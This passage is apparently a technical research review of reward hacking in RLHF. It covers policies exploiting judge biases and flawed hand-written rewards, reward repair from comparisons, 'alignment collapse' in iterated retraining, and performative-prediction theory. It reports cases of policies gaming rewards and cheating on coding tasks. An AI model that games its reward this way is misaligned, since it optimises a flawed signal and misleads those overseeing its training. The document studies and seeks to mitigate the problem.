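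Some flaws also spread because they tend to accompany good responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias, such as favouring certain words or self-praise, and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. This happened in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. The policy tended to start exploiting a bias sooner if responses with the favoured feature were also more likely to be good early in training, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the quality.

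Many of the counselling habits probably have this advantage. Good counsellors reflect a patient's words back, ask questions and explain why an exercise might help, so a policy learning to counsel well will do more of all three before it starts to overdo them.

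## Repairing hand-written rewards in simulated control tasks

Repeated correction has worked better in simulated control tasks than in counselling, where *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports that the policy exploited the reward model again after it was retrained. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with hand-written rewards. These are formulas, such as "average speed of all vehicles", that often leave out something the designer cares about. The team used comparisons to correct each formula over several rounds, and the corrected rewards produced policies close to the best achievable.

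### How the repair works

The tasks come from a benchmark for reward hacking, in which training on a plausible reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Hand-written reward | What the policy learned to do | What the true reward measures | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Average speed of all vehicles | Block the on-ramp so that cars already on the highway can drive fast | Average commute time | 361 |
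| Glucose monitoring | Low spending on insulin and hospital visits | Save money at the expense of the patient's health | The patient's health risk | 1,521 |
| Pandemic response | Health and the economy | Keep strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Health, the economy and the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

The team also used a fourth task, a toy problem in which a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. It is simple enough to show why some methods fail.

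Each task comes with a reference policy that is safe but mediocre. In traffic control, for instance, it imitates a few demonstrations from a standard model of human driving. A round of repair has four steps:

1. The team trains a policy on the current reward. In the three main tasks it restarts from the reference policy's weights every time, much like the restarts that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.
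2. The new policy and the reference policy each produce the same number of trajectories. A trajectory is the record of one run of the simulation.
3. A program standing in for a human rater compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, using the true reward.
4. The team fits a correction to all the comparisons so far and adds it to the hand-written reward.

The corrected reward is

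$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $g$ the correction, which is a neural network.

The 6,241 comparisons per round in the pandemic task involve only 158 trajectories, 79 from each policy. A human rater could probably provide much of the same information with far less work by ranking those 158 trajectories.

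### Why the correction lowers scores

Let $D^+$ be the comparisons that the hand-written reward already gets right, and $D^-$ the ones it gets wrong. In each comparison, $\tau_w$ is the preferred trajectory and $\tau_l$ the other one, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a trajectory. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

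The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is low when the corrected reward agrees with the rater. The second term penalises any correction to a pair that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. For pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly, the third term penalises changes to the preferred trajectory's score, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the other trajectory's score.

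Comparisons alone can't determine whether to raise one score or lower the other, because they depend only on the difference between the two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose to lower scores because they expect hand-written rewards to be too generous more often than too harsh. They note that most known examples of reward hacking involve rewards that are too generous.

Lowering the overrated behavior's score also encourages the policy to try something new. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 points for blocking the on-ramp, 6 for driving like the reference policy and 8 for a merging strategy that no policy has tried. Blocking is really worth 2, and the other two scores are accurate. The rater prefers the reference policy's driving to blocking. If the correction cuts the score for blocking to 5, the next policy will try the merging strategy, which is the best of the three. If it raises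 the reference policy's score to 11, the next policy will copy the reference policy.

The method can still stop too early. Suppose there is a fourth strategy worth 9 points, which the hand-written reward scores at 7. Once the policy has learned the merging strategy, it beats the reference policy in every comparison, as the hand-written reward already predicts. The comparisons therefore lead to no further correction, and the policy never finds the better strategy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a similar example.

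The assumption that rewards are too generous was not essential. The two penalties weaken as correctly ranked comparisons accumulate, so the data can eventually override them. The team tested deliberately over-harsh rewards in three of the tasks, and repair still worked, although the tomato task needed more comparisons. Repair failed in the tomato task when the starting reward was a randomly initialised network, which contained no information about the task.

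### Results against other methods

The team compared repair with two ways of learning a reward from scratch. One was similar to Christiano and colleagues' method, and the other also penalised the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Two more baselines learned a correction to the hand-written reward with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, one with such a penalty and one without. The last baseline collected no comparisons and trained on the flawed reward while keeping the policy near the reference.

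After two rounds, repairing the hand-written reward did much better than every baseline in glucose monitoring (3,042 comparisons) and pandemic response (12,482 comparisons). In traffic control, after 722 comparisons, it did as well as learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every baseline in every task, and its policies clearly outperformed the reference policies.

The original results came from only three random seeds. The team later added six more for repair and the four baselines that use comparisons. Repair was significantly better than all four baselines in at least one round of every task except traffic control, and none of the four was significantly better than repair in any round after comparisons began.

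Repair was also steadier in most tasks. With the other methods, policies often alternated between getting worse and recovering as comparisons accumulated. In the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward learned from scratch counted every visit, so the policy stayed at a single tomato and collected points indefinitely. The comparisons had correctly shown that more tomatoes were better, but the reward model generalized incorrectly from them.

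Much of repair's advantage came from the reference policy. In the tomato task, the hand-written reward mistakenly treats all the tomatoes as watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler. One baseline compared the current policy's trajectories mostly with each other, and they all went to the sprinkler. The better ones happened to pass more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes and the robot kept taking the same route. Wolf and colleagues' simulation had the same potential weakness because both responses in each pair came from one policy.

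When Hatgis-Kessell's team replaced half of the comparisons with pairs drawn only from the current policy, early results got worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, and later results got worse in glucose monitoring. But in the pandemic task, the mixture eventually did better than the standard version.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since replacing it with a randomly initialised policy made little difference to performance. It seems to need only trajectories that differ from the current policy's, so that the exploit appears on just one side of the comparison.

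Using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss also made repair less stable and led to worse policies in all four tasks. Removing just one of the two penalties made results worse only in pandemic response and glucose monitoring.

These results may slightly overstate absolute performance, because the team chose learning rates and network sizes using comparisons that included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. A developer who needed to repair a reward wouldn't have such a policy. But the team tuned the from-scratch rewards the same way, so this probably doesn't explain why repair outperformed them.

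### What the regret bound covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which is how far the policies used in the comparisons fall short of the best possible policy, added up over all rounds. After $T$ rounds, regret is at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round is therefore at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from the same factors, so running four times as many rounds roughly halves the bound on that average.

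The proof assumes that a trajectory's true value is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights and features are bounded, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. One version also assumes that the developers know exactly how the environment responds to each action. The other drops this assumption, but its bound grows with the number of states and actions, so it is useful only for small problems.

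The algorithm used to prove the bound also differs from the one the team tested on the main tasks. The reference policy is usually not the best policy, so using it in every round would add a fixed amount of regret each time. The algorithm in the proof avoids this by tracking which policies could still be the best. If the data rule out the reference policy, it compares two other policies whose relative value is still very uncertain. This tracking isn't feasible in the larger tasks, so the team kept using the reference policy there.

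The team tested the full algorithm on three tiny artificial problems, each with six states and three actions. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. They had to make the confidence margin much narrower than the theorem requires, because with the required margin the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

A separate theorem covers the version used in the main tasks, but its guarantee is weaker. With unlimited data and error-free preferences, the repaired reward's optimal policy is at least as good as the reference policy, which guarantees very little if the reference policy is random. The theorem's full statement also requires that the latest retraining left the optimal policy unchanged. It therefore describes the result if the process converges, but does not prove that it will.

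### Training new policies on the finished reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also froze the finished rewards in the three main tasks and trained new policies on them with new random seeds. These policies were again near optimal. When the team continued training for longer than it had during repair, performance held steady or improved in traffic control and pandemic response but eventually got worse in glucose monitoring.

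This is the best evidence of optimum convergence so far, at least for two of the tasks. The extended training is a harder test than the new seeds, because it can lead a policy to behaviour that never appeared in the comparisons. The new seeds mainly rule out luck, since every round of repair had already restarted the policy.

The team had also shortened policy training during repair to save computing time. They could therefore have missed exploits that take longer to learn, and this may have happened in glucose monitoring. Another round of comparisons, using trajectories from the long-trained policy, would have shown whether repair could fix the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead advise training new policies for only as long as the policies used during repair. That advice is sensible, but it means the reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

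They designed the test in response to McKinney and colleagues, whose learned rewards often failed it. In the running-robot experiment, McKinney's team kept the number of comparisons at 2,000, varied the total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, and trained 50 new policies for each setting. More training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse.

A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned points for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely visited the outer room, so few comparisons included its squares, and a single reward network sometimes scored some of them very highly. New policies trained on such a network were inconsistent, and many earned almost nothing. When McKinney's team averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. The original policies performed about the same with one network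 or five, so testing only those policies would have missed the problem.

Some learned rewards fail less badly. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports the same test on two simulated walking robots. New policies usually did slightly worse than the originals on one robot, and did better or worse on the other depending on the type of reward and the amount of feedback.

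Hatgis-Kessell's rewards may have done better than McKinney's partly because they started from a hand-written formula, which gives some guidance even in states that no comparison covers. The reference policy also kept adding different behaviour to the data, while the comparisons from McKinney's longest-trained policies were mostly between good runs.

Hatgis-Kessell's test may also have been easier. McKinney's new policies started from random weights and had to learn everything from the reward. Hatgis-Kessell's appear to have started from the reference policy's weights, as in the repair rounds, so they could skip the unskilled early stage where McKinney's rewards probably gave the worst guidance.

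### Why these rewards may be easier to repair

The hand-written traffic and pandemic rewards each seem to have one serious flaw. The pandemic reward, for example, leaves out a single cost. In glucose monitoring, the hand-written reward measures money and the true reward measures health, so the correction has to supply most of what matters. Glucose monitoring also has by far the longest simulations, at 5,760 steps compared with 192 and 300 for the other two tasks. Either difference could help explain why it was the only task in which longer training caused problems.

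The simulated rater was also unusually consistent. It sometimes mislabelled close pairs, but it always judged by the true reward, so a policy had no lasting bias to exploit. In the tomato task, making the rater slightly noisier did no harm, but doubling the noise setting lowered performance. Doubling it would reduce the rater's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, often disagreed with its researchers, and some of their errors were systematic.

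Finally, the policies had few ways to exploit the reward. At each step, the pandemic policy chose among three actions, the glucose policy picked one number and the traffic policy picked ten. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so fixing one exploit leaves it with far more alternatives.

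## A game-theoretic account of why retraining can fail

Repair worked well in the control tasks, where the rater judged by the true reward. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that iterated RLHF has a weakness that correct labels may not remove. The weakness is that policy training treats the current reward model as fixed, even though the policy's responses will become training data for the next one.

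### The policy moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower then chooses the best reply to it. The standard example from economics is a large firm that sets its output before a smaller rival does. The leader does best by working out how the follower would reply to each possible move and choosing accordingly.

Here the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's. The game then has two levels:

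$$\max_\theta F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

$J$ is the usual policy objective, the average reward score minus the KL penalty. $L$ is the reward model's average error on the policy's responses, plus a regularisation term. So $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the reward model that developers would get by retraining fully on responses from policy $\theta$.

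Standard policy training holds $\phi$ at its current value and maximises $J$. A foresighted policy would maximise $F$, the score it would get after the reward model is retrained on its responses.

Gauthier and colleagues begin with a simplified case in which the rater gives each response its true value, $U(x,y)$, and the reward model minimises squared error. They then derive a similar result for comparisons.

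### Splitting the policy's gradient

The gradient of $F$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to raise $F$ fastest. By the chain rule, it has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{ordinary part}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering part}}$$

Standard training uses the ordinary part. The steering part measures how a change in the policy would alter the next reward model, and how that would alter the policy's score.

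The difficult term is $d\phi^*/d\theta$. At the best fit, the slope of the reward model's loss is zero, so $\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = 0$. This has to remain true as $\theta$ changes. Differentiating both sides gives

$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\phi$. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the best fit.

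The policy affects $L$ only by changing how often each response appears in the data. The effect of the whole policy is therefore a sum of the effects of single responses, and statisticians already have a tool for those. An influence function gives the rate at which the best-fitting parameters move when one data point gets slightly more weight:

$$I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

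Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on that response. With squared error, the influence is zero if the reward model already scores the response correctly. Substituting $I$ into the steering part shows that maximising $F$ amounts to ordinary policy training on a different reward:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \bar g \cdot I(x,y)$$

The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of change in $\phi$ that would raise the policy's average score fastest. A response gets a bonus if training the next reward model on it would raise that average, and a penalty if doing so would lower it.

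For example, suppose replies differ only in how many suggestions they make. A reply with $y$ suggestions has a true value of $6y - y^2$, which is 9 for three suggestions, 5 for five and 0 for six. The reward model gives $\phi$ points per suggestion, where $\phi$ is the only parameter it learns. If half of the policy's replies make three suggestions and half make six, the best fit is $\phi = 0.6$.

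| Suggestions | True value | Reward score | Steering term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.80 | +4.32 | 6.12 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.60 | −4.32 | −0.72 |

Ordinary training would favour replies with six suggestions, but the effective reward favours three, because training on more six-suggestion replies would lower $\phi$ and therefore every score.

Foresight should also help for a more general reason. If training can adjust a constant in the reward model, a least-squares fit makes the average score of the policy's responses equal to their average label. A policy that maximises its average score after retraining then also maximises its average label, apart from the KL penalty, however crude the reward model is. This is useful only if the labels are right. If raters give high marks to made-up references, as in the library example, a foresighted policy would produce more of them.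 The argument also doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, which don't determine the constant.

### Why correct labels may not remove the error

Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when ordinary training fails to reach the foresighted solution. In their account, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting responses "reinforces the very errors" the policy exploits.

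This is hard to reconcile with their own formula for a single training step on a correctly labelled response. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the response's score by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(R_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

If the reward model overrates the response, the label lowers the score and reduces the error. An appendix to the paper gives a more plausible explanation for why retraining can fail. It suggests that by the time the reward model has corrected one overestimate, the policy has moved to another region where the scores are unreliable.

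Retraining doesn't eventually correct every region, although it would under ideal conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if a model can represent any function and every input keeps some chance of appearing, changing how often each input appears doesn't change the best fit. Under those conditions, a reward model with correct labels and unlimited data would need only one retraining.

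Real reward models have limited capacity and data. A language model gives every possible response some probability, but raters will never see one that appears once in a billion samples.

The suggestions example shows the effect of limited capacity. If the policy maximises its score minus $0.1y^2$, which stands in for the KL penalty, it makes $5\phi$ suggestions. If it always makes $y$ suggestions, the reward model fits their true value exactly with $\phi = 6 - y$. Both conditions hold when $\phi = 1$ and $y = 5$.

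At that point, a five-suggestion reply has a score and a true value of 5, so adding correct labels for such replies changes nothing. The ordinary gradient is also zero. But the reward model gives only 3 points to a three-suggestion reply, which is worth 9. The steering part of the gradient is −5, because one more suggestion would lower the refitted $\phi$ by one point and so reduce the score by 5 points. A foresighted policy would make about 2.7 suggestions, for a true value of 8.9.

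Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for linear reward models, which multiply each feature of an action by a weight and sum the results. The policy always moves in the direction of the weights, so each label shows only whether the weights are too large or too small in that direction. Retraining therefore rescales the weights without changing their proportions. Under the theorem's conditions, including small retraining steps, the process converges to a point beyond the best one in that direction. If the weights started with the wrong proportions, as random weights almost certainly would, even that best point is worse than the true optimum.

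### The ten-dimensional simulation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. Computing the exact term would require inverting $H$, which is impractical for a large model. One simplified version uses the formula for a single training step, without the learning rate. It penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones, but computing it requires their true values.

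The main simulation tests this version on an artificial task. An action is a list of ten numbers, and one particular list has the highest true value, 10. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 training steps and the reward model, a small neural network, receives five new samples with correct labels. The reward model trains only on the latest 50 samples, which come from the last ten rounds.

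With standard training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. The foresighted policy reached the peak, and its advantage held across five random seeds.

Gauthier and colleagues then changed the reward model but left policy training standard. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, even with only 50 samples. With the small network, keeping 1, 50 or 500 samples made no consistent difference, but keeping every sample let the policy approach the peak.

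They emphasise the small network's limited capacity, but the last result suggests that capacity is only part of the explanation, because the small network could guide the policy close to the peak once it had enough of the right data. The collapse seems to require both a small network and the loss of old samples, which makes it similar to the forgetting that Shirali and colleagues describe.

The samples were also unusually similar. The policy varied each number in its actions with a standard deviation of at most 0.1, which fell to 0.001 by the end. Even 500 recent samples therefore covered very little of the space. A language model's responses to thousands of prompts vary far more.

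The main simulation is therefore a poor match for usual practice in iterated RLHF. Anthropic and Meta kept their earlier comparisons, and pooling worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. A larger reward model or a complete history repaired most of the damage without any foresight, but developers can't be sure either would be enough for a much harder task.

The mathematics also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that it has a single lowest point. Otherwise, $\phi^*(\theta)$ may not be unique and the formula for its derivative may not apply. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature at 81 points in one run of the simulation, and the assumption failed at all of them. The simplified correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as the version that uses $H^{-1}$. That supports the simplification, but neither version necessarily predicts how retraining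 will change a reward model that violates the assumption.

### The test with a small language model

The other experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The reward model was also a pretrained language model, but the experiment trained only its final layer. Retraining could therefore only reweight features computed by the rest of the network, which is close to the linear case where collapse is most likely. In practice, reward model training usually adjusts much more of the network.

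Training lasted 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses of up to 32 tokens to one prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, or the highest corrected score in the foresighted versions. A frozen copy of the original Llama model stood in for the human rater. The reward model was updated on comparisons between the chosen response and one written by the frozen copy.

One foresighted version used the frozen copy's true preferences to calculate the correction for all eight responses. The other, called lookahead, used only the latest change in the reward model. If an update has just lowered the reward model's preference for a kind of response, lookahead treats the drop as evidence that the model still overrates that kind.

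Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the resulting policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| True preferences against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

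The first result is clear for these policies, but the comparison was unequal. The version with true preferences used the rater's opinion of all eight responses at every step, while the standard version used a label only for the response it chose.

The rater also used a very narrow measure of quality, the probability of a response under the original Llama model. The policy started from the same model, so the correction may have helped largely by keeping the policy close to its starting point, which a stronger KL penalty might also have done. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include the original model.

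Lookahead is the version that developers could use, and its advantage was small. Almost half of the comparisons were ties. The one-sided $p$-value was 0.029, or about 0.057 in a two-sided test, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Each method was also trained only once, so these figures don't account for variation between training runs.

Lookahead correctly identified the direction of the reward model's error about 93% of the time. It may have done worse because the size of the correction also matters, or because the other version benefited from its extra information in some other way. The experiment compares only the final policies, so it doesn't show whether the standard policy's quality rose and then collapsed.

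### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory that Wolf and colleagues applied to iterated RLHF. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let $\mathcal D(\phi)$ be the data that result from using model $\phi$. Retraining then follows the rule

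$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big]$$

In iterated RLHF, $\phi$ is the reward model, and $\mathcal D(\phi)$ contains labelled responses from a policy trained against $\phi$. At a stable point, retraining leaves the reward model unchanged, so $\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t$.

For a smooth, strongly convex loss, Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem requires

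$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and the smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

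If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may not converge. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. If the model is retrained on the latest outcome each time, its prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although a constant prediction of ½ would have a lower squared error.

In the suggestions example, the policy's penalty affects how strongly the policy responds to $\phi$. With a penalty of $0.1y^2$, changing $\phi$ by one point changes the policy by five suggestions, which changes the refitted $\phi$ by five points in the opposite direction. Full retraining therefore swings further from the stable point each round, though retraining in small steps would still reach it. With a penalty of $y^2$, the same change in $\phi$ changes the refitted $\phi$ by only half a point, so full retraining converges to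 two suggestions, with a true value of 8.

A language model policy can be even more sensitive. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that training on a flawed reward can make a policy jump to a qualitatively different style of behaviour. Sensitivity is therefore probably a more serious obstacle in iterated RLHF than the lack of convexity. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the convexity requirement, but requires a stronger assumption about sensitivity.

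Using older data can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging the last two rounds of data guarantees convergence for somewhat more sensitive problems, without changing which points are stable. In the alternating example, a model that starts at 0 and fits all the outcomes so far settles close to ½.

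*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the sensitivity condition by choosing at random among the models from all rounds. This mixture becomes stable if the models' average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, however strongly the models affect the data. In iterated RLHF, this would mean keeping each round's reward model and policy, and picking one of these pairs at random.

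### Stable but bad

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best model are close if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Retraining can still converge when the data respond too strongly for this to hold.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In a version with simple numbers, the model is a single number $\phi$, the data are $z = 0.75\phi$, and the loss is $-\phi z + \frac{1}{2}\phi^2$. Retraining sets the new $\phi$ equal to $z$, so each round multiplies $\phi$ by 0.75 and it shrinks towards zero, where the loss is 0. Every other value of $\phi$ has a lower loss on the data it produces. For example, $\phi = 1$ produces $z = 0.75$ and has a loss of −0.25.

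Wolf and colleagues suggest that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised, since it would still be the best fit after a policy had trained against it. This is true in a limited sense, but closing the gap between score and quality doesn't guarantee high quality. In the suggestions example, the stable reward model scores the policy's replies exactly right, so the process has reached optimum convergence, but the replies are worth only 5 when replies worth 9 were available.

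More labels on the policy's own replies wouldn't reveal this problem, because every label would match the score of 5. To expose it, a rater would have to judge a reply with fewer suggestions, and the policy no longer writes those. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' reference policy could supply such replies, but a reward model that can learn only a fixed number of points per suggestion couldn't fit the labels for both kinds of reply.

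## Where the precedent holds and where it breaks

People search for errors in the NLI and hate speech cases, while in the reward model cases the search happens through policy training. This table shows how each process worked.

| Case | Searcher | Labeller | Rounds | Earlier data kept? | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Crowd workers | Other crowd workers | 3 | Yes | Other researchers' stress tests |
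| Hate speech detection | Trained annotators | Other annotators | 4 | Yes | HateCheck |
| Twenty-round NLI study | Crowd workers | Other crowd workers | 20 | Yes | Expert-written test, HANS, MultiNLI |
| Formal model | Ideal annotators | The same annotators, who make no mistakes | Any number | Yes | Exact error rate |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Policies | Crowdworkers | About 5 | Yes | None, as crowdworkers also judged the result |
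| Llama 2 | Policies | Human raters | 14 batches, 5 policies | Yes | Second reward model, GPT-4 |
| Four-round simulation | Policies | Gold reward model | 4 | Yes, in the best version | None, as the gold reward also set the labels |
| Counselling | One policy | List of penalties plus the old reward model | 1 | Yes | MindEval |
| Control tasks | Policies | Program using the true reward | Several | Yes | None, as the true reward also set the labels |
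| Ten-number simulation | One policy | True value | 4,000 | Latest 50 samples only | None, as the true value also set the labels |

The outcomes are below. The first four cases involve no policy, so optimum convergence doesn't apply to them.

| Case | Search convergence | Test convergence | Optimum convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Partial, mostly when the target model changed | Better on numbers, flat on negation and word overlap | – |
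| Hate speech detection | Stopped after round 3 | Yes, on a test that overlapped with the writers' instructions | – |
| Twenty-round NLI study | Yes | Partial on the ten passages, none elsewhere | – |
| Formal model | Can fail | Can stall above zero | – |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Not reported | Lowest accuracy on the newest data | Gap remained |
| Llama 2 | More near-ties, which is ambiguous | Accuracy still rising at the end | No divergence from the second reward model |
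| Four-round simulation | Not measured | Not measured | Gap narrowed but didn't close |
| Counselling | No, a new search found 15 habits | Accuracy flat | No |
| Control tasks | Not measured | Not measured | Close in two of three main tasks |
| Ten-number simulation | Not measured | Not measured | No with a small network, nearly with a large one |

The control tasks came closest to optimum convergence, though with a labeller that always judged by the right standard.

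### What carries over

Both processes tend to improve most in the first few rounds. The hate speech classifier levelled off after its third round, and Wolf and colleagues found that most of their methods gained little after three. Shirali and colleagues also concluded that progress could stall at three rounds, though three may not be a natural limit.

The NLI work predicts the shape of the curve fairly well, but not the round at which it flattens, because the size of a round varies. It was 550 hypotheses in the twenty-round study, 1,000 comparisons in the four-round simulation and up to 249,356 comparisons at Meta. Rounds of equal size also add a smaller proportion of new data each time, whereas Meta's batches grew, and its reward models were still improving at the end.

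Keeping old data also helps in both settings. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to recognise exploits, using a store of past exploits as training data. The policy it supervised cheated on 25.0% of coding tasks when the store could hold 250 exploits, and on 18.4% when it could hold 1,000. Doubling the store to 2,000 made almost no further difference.

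However, old data can preserve old mistakes, as MultiNLI did with the word-overlap shortcut. A reward model could similarly keep learning from early comparisons in which raters favoured padded responses. Developers should probably keep the old responses but have people recheck some of the labels.

The third lesson is to use a test set built outside the data collection process. The twenty-round study needed the expert test and HANS to show where its model had really improved. Reward model developers need a similar test, but it is harder to build without an answer key. The people who write the test need more time or knowledge than the ordinary raters, or they will probably miss the same errors.

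### Looking for variety or following the score

Once retraining stops a trick from fooling the model, NLI writers can no longer earn a bonus with it, so they have a reason to try another.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* gives some evidence that retraining the model encourages writers to vary their examples. Hypotheses in the updated-model arm resembled their nearest matches slightly less, scoring 39.5 for similarity, compared with 41.2 in the ordinary arm and 41.9 in the fixed-model arm. Sentence structure also became more complex over the rounds only in the updated-model arm. These differences are small, but writers facing the fixed model could also earn the bonus, so the bonus alone does not seem to explain the added variety.

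Policy training has no such incentive. If a habit raises the score, training makes it more common, and it keeps raising the score until the reward changes. By the end of the unpenalised counselling run, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 listed habits. In creative writing, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* found repetition even in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

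The two kinds of search therefore produce very different training data. Writers spread their examples over many errors, while a policy's samples may contain hundreds of examples of the current exploit and hardly any of the next one. Relabelling those samples can correct the current exploit but leave the next for another round. The next exploit needn't be the most overrated one, since the exposure score also depends on how often the policy already produces each exploit.

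Policies search on a much larger scale than human writers. The counselling policy generated about 102,000 replies in one training run, while the writers in each arm of the twenty-round study produced 11,000 hypotheses. Policy training can also act on score differences too small for a person to notice.

A person writing adversarial examples for natural language inference starts with a label in mind and can tell immediately when the model disagrees. Policy training, by contrast, reinforces high-scoring replies whether they are good or bad, so raters still have to separate the replies that exploit the reward model from the good ones.

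### Average error and worst-case error

Researchers usually judge a classifier by the share of test items it gets wrong. A shortcut that causes an error on one item in a thousand raises that share by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if a reward model has an equally rare error, a policy trained against it can learn to produce mostly outputs that trigger the error.

Suppose that all responses are equally good and that a reward model scores them correctly, except for one kind that it overrates by $\Delta$ points. The starting policy produces that kind with probability $p$. Under the KL-penalised objective, its share of the optimal policy's output is

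$$\frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\tau}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Let $p$ be 0.001 and $\Delta$ be 3. On the starting policy's responses, the reward model's average error is only 0.003 points. The exploit's share of the optimal policy's output is 2% when $\tau$ is 1, 29% when $\tau$ is 0.5 and almost 100% when $\tau$ is 0.1.

For a rare exploit, the share passes one half when roughly

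$$\Delta > \tau\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

This gives a rough idea of which errors the policy can reach. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the optimal policy would mostly produce a response overrated by 3 points even if the starting policy wrote it only once in ten trillion samples. Actual training would almost certainly never find that response, because it can reinforce only what it samples. The worst error that matters is therefore the worst one training can find, which depends on the length of the run as well as the penalty.

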